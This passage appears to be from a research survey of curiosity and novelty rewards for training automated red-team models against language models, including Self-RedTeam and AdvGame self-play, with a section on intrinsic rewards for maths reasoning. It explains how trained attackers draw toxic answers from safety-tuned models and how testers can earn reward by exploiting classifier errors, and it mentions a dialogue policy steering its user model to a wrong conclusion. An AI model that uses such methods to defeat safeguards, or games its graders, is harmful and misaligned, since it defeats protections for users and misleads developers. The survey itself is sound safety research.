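If both prompts scored 0.9, the formula would favour neither. But as Hong and colleagues point out, training reinforces whichever successful prompts the tester finds first, and the first two terms don't reward it for looking for others.

The novelty rewards change this because they depend on what the tester has already written. With a single novelty reward weighted at 1, a near-copy of an old prompt with a toxicity score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 gets a total reward of 0, while a new prompt with a toxicity score of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.3.

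### How well the curious tester did

Hong and colleagues compared their method with plain reinforcement learning, with a version that rewards variety in the target's answers, and with two methods that give the tester instructions or examples without training it. They trained each tester three times. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the curious tester drew about as many toxic answers as the other trained testers, but its successful prompts were much more varied. When the targets were models that follow instructions, it also drew more toxic answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring more helps in that setting because successful prompts are harder to find.

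Simpler methods did not match it. Making the tester sample its words more randomly increased diversity far less, and the entropy bonus alone slightly increased diversity in meaning but did not change the overlap in wording.

The curious tester also found 196 prompts that drew answers scored as toxic from the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to avoid such answers. Sixteen authors and colleagues found none in 100 attempts, but that is too few for a strong comparison. If the tester wrote 40,000 prompts, as it did in the other instruction-following tests, about 0.5% of them succeeded, and a random sample of 100 would contain no successes about 61% of the time.

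### Control of the target or variety of wording

The novelty rewards compare the tester's prompts only with one another, so they would be the same even if the target gave every prompt the same answer. The tester therefore learns what affects the target only through R(y), while the novelty rewards encourage it to try more varied prompts.

Suppose a target model gives toxic answers to every prompt about one subject and to no others. If the tester raises that subject half the time, its choice of subject carries ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information about whether the answer will be toxic. Raising the subject in 1,000 different ways doesn't increase that information, but each new wording can earn the tester a novelty reward.

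In these experiments, rewarding variety in the target's answers produced less varied prompts, because the tester can keep getting varied answers from an old prompt. Unlike empowerment, it also rewards the tester when the target merely answers the same prompt differently each time, which gives the tester no control.

Measures of quality and diversity can't show whether the tester has learned what controls the target. A better test would change one feature of a prompt at a time and check whether the tester can predict the effect on the target. Later work has mostly continued to reward novelty in the prompts. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for trained testers, includes five methods, among them the one by Hong and colleagues and a successor, which both reward prompts for differing from one another.

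### Attackers and defenders trained together

A target that learns from successful attacks could make the tester look for new ones even without a novelty reward. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both sides of a game called Self-RedTeam. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless request when it plays the attacker, then answers the rewritten version when it plays the defender. In both roles, it first writes out reasoning that the other role can't see.

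The defender earns a reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the negative of this reward, plus a bonus for keeping the original intent of the request. Because some requests are harmless, the defender can't win by refusing everything.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) objects to making the attacker's and defender's rewards exact opposites, because the attacker can then win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a safe reply nor a helpful one. The objection applies partly to Self-RedTeam. If both parts of its game reward have size 1, and the classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the attacker's reward for a harmful request is 2 if the defender gives a harmful answer, 0 if it writes gibberish and −2 if it refuses. The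 attacker therefore gains by getting gibberish instead of a refusal, though less than by getting a harmful answer.

In AdvGame, the attacker tries to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The attacker and defender are separate models. The stated reason is that a model able to write attacks is unsafe as a defender. The judge picks the better of two results instead of giving a score, because language models are more reliable at comparisons. The resulting defender is reportedly both more helpful and harder to attack.

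These games resemble Adversarial Surprise in having two policies with conflicting goals, but they reward different things:

| Game | First policy's reward | Second policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Surprise | Surprise in what Control observes later | The negative of Explore's reward |
| Self-RedTeam | Harmful answers and mistaken decisions about refusing | The negative of the attacker's game reward |
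| AdvGame | Helpful answers to harmful requests, and deflections of harmless ones | Deflections of harmful requests, and helpful answers to harmless ones |

Explore receives less reward for returning to a familiar situation, but neither language-model game has a term for surprise or novelty. Repeating a successful attack therefore earns the same reward each time until the defender learns to resist it, so only the defender's learning can keep the attacks varied.

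The theorem for Adversarial Surprise concerns how much of the environment the agent visits, whereas Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if both sides play perfectly. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero in their simplified game, so a perfect defender averages at least zero. No single prompt can lead to a score below zero either, because a perfect attacker would already be using it. The proof covers only safety as the scoring model measures it, and it doesn't show that training will reach perfect play.

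### Whether a learning defender keeps attacks varied

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender came to use one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. The self-play attacks also had a higher perplexity under the original model, 24.74 compared with 8.62 for the fixed-defender attacks. The average surprise therefore differed by about 1.05 nats per token (a word or part of a word).

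The variety of the attacks was not due to the learning defender alone. When the two roles played without private reasoning, the attacks were less varied than those of the attacker facing a fixed defender. Surprising text is also not necessarily a better test, since an odd phrasing can be improbable without revealing a new weakness.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that attacks can become less varied even when the defender learns. The attacker's only reward was for attacks that a classifier classed as successful. In three runs, its first-attempt success rate on test requests rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the spread in meaning among its attacks fell by 37% to 39%. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied at first, so a short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion.

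A follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared a learning defender with a fixed one. The table shows how much of the original spread the attacks retained:

| Defender | After 12 rounds of attacker training | After 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 89% | 55% |
| Fixed | 50% | 52% |

Training the defender delayed the narrowing by about six rounds but didn't prevent it. The length of the delay is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind, and the two runs differed by 16 percentage points in the first two rounds, when their designs were identical.

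One likely reason is that the defender learned too little. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimisation steps, and by the end 57% to 65% of training attacks still succeeded against it, so the attacker was under little pressure to find different ones. Similarly, in the four-room house, Explore keeps returning to the screen if Control seldom turns it off. Liu and colleagues may have seen more lasting variety because they used stronger defender training, private reasoning and a much larger set of requests.

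In the follow-up, the attacks' wording remained as varied as before, measured by shared three-word sequences, while their spread in meaning fell by about half. Longer attacks account for part of this measured drop. A novelty reward based only on wording would probably have missed the narrowing in meaning. The reward for differences in meaning used by Hong and colleagues might have countered it, but Tava did not test one.

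Against both fixed and learning defenders, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. This suggests that success depended partly on features that carried over from one attack to the next, though the comparison doesn't identify those features or show that the attacker represented them.

### Random answers, model updates and mistaken scores

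A language model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. A tester rewarded for surprise at the answer could increase its reward by asking for long, open-ended text. An answer of 200 tokens with an average surprise of 1 nat each would yield 200 nats, however well the tester understood the target. This is much like action-dependent noise, because the tester's prompt triggers the randomness.

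Rewarding surprise at the classifier's verdict instead would remove the incentive for length but create another problem. Even with perfect forecasts, the tester would get the most reward from prompts that succeed half the time and none from those that always succeed. It would learn to avoid the most reliable failures, which a developer most needs to know about. Hong and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the novelty of the prompt. Experimenters can also remove most of the randomness by making the target always choose its most probable token, as Tava did.

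Updating the target would renew a reward based on prediction error, as a change in a person's habits would. This could be useful because the tester would have a reason to recheck old weaknesses. An update wouldn't renew a reward for novel prompts. If the tester keeps its record of earlier prompts, it loses reward for trying them again, even though the target may now respond differently. Emptying the record after each update would remove this penalty.

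Classifier mistakes are a problem even without a surprise reward. A classifier that wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless answers would produce about 200 false successes in 40,000 attempts, close to the 196 successes that Hong and colleagues found with Llama 2. Several of their printed examples seem to be polite but misguided corrections, including one with a toxicity score of 94%. The target had been instructed to explain when a question didn't make sense, which may account for these replies. The examples don't show how many of the 196 were mistakes.

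Training makes the classifier's errors worse than random ones, because the tester learns to produce whatever the classifier scores highly. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a tester may earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. A novelty reward could then encourage the tester to look for new kinds of grading error.

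A second judge can help detect this. Liu and colleagues trained a model with one classifier, evaluated it with another, and still found improvement on 8 of 11 measures. They also used separate judges for attacks that adapted to the target. These checks are good evidence that the defender's gains weren't specific to one classifier, but weaker evidence about whether each attack counted as a success was real. Tava used a single classifier without a human check, so some of the narrowing could reflect that classifier's biases.

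### Curiosity rewards for solving problems

Researchers also use intrinsic rewards to train language models on tasks such as mathematics. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, these tasks often reward only the final answer, the same difficulty that led researchers to use curiosity in mazes and games.

The simplest approach is to reward the model for writing text to which it assigns low probability. But the model can then earn the reward by choosing unlikely words, so it is the source of its own noise. *CDE* (2025) rewards this kind of surprise but limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward, to discourage improbable answers of poor quality.

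Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026) report a promising result and a failure in *SuS*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and tested it on 200 others. Their reward includes a measure of the model's solution strategy and a surprise term, which is high when the model succeeds despite a low predicted chance of success. For a correct answer, the surprise term is 0.9 if the predicted chance was 10% and 0.1 if it was 90%.

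| Training reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 12.1% | 37.1% |
| Bonus for improbable text | 12.1% | 37.1% |
| Surprise and strategy bonus | 14.2% | 46.8% |

The bonus for improbable text brought no improvement. The other bonus helped mainly when the model had several attempts, which suggests that the model learned more varied solutions. The gain on a single attempt was about four problems out of 200 and could easily be chance. The paper also defines the strategy measure inconsistently. The version in the main text rewards the model for keeping to a strategy, while the version in the algorithm rewards it for changing strategy.

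A small bonus can have a large effect if it is added before rewards are normalized. A common training method normalizes each answer's reward by subtracting the average for a group of answers, then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two correct answers that each have a reward of 1, and one receives a novelty bonus of 0.2. If the bonus is added before normalization, the answers score 1 and −1, so training discourages one correct answer as strongly as it encourages the other. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds the bonus after normalization, which would give scores of 0.2 and 0 in this example.

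*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the Intrinsic Curiosity Module to training language models on human preferences. The module's prediction error is used to reward the model for reaching unfamiliar points in a text, which is meant to make its answers more varied.

### Rewarding a model's own confidence

A model can also be rewarded for agreeing with itself, so training doesn't require known correct answers. Suppose it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and various others otherwise. If each answer's reward is the share of attempts that agree with it, the wrong answer gets 0.4 and the correct one 0.3. Training can raise the reward to 1 by making the model always give the wrong answer. If the correct answer had been the most common, the same training could have made the model always right, because the reward strengthens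 whatever the model already tends to say.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) bases its reward on a more elaborate measure, how consistently the steps of a solution point towards its final answer. It adds a curiosity reward because answers may become more alike during training, which leaves fewer alternatives to compare. The curiosity reward favours steps the model considers improbable, so it works against the consistency reward, which favours agreement.

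Two experiments show the risk of rewarding confidence or predictability. In one, a dialogue policy steered its user model towards a wrong conclusion. In the other, language-model agents earned rewards for predicting observations, and their training collapsed. Neither experiment involved mathematical answers, so they don't show how often such failures occur with those.

None of these papers reports that a developer has used a curiosity, surprise or confidence reward in a deployed system. Hong and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Tava trained their testers against models with published weights rather than services that people were using.
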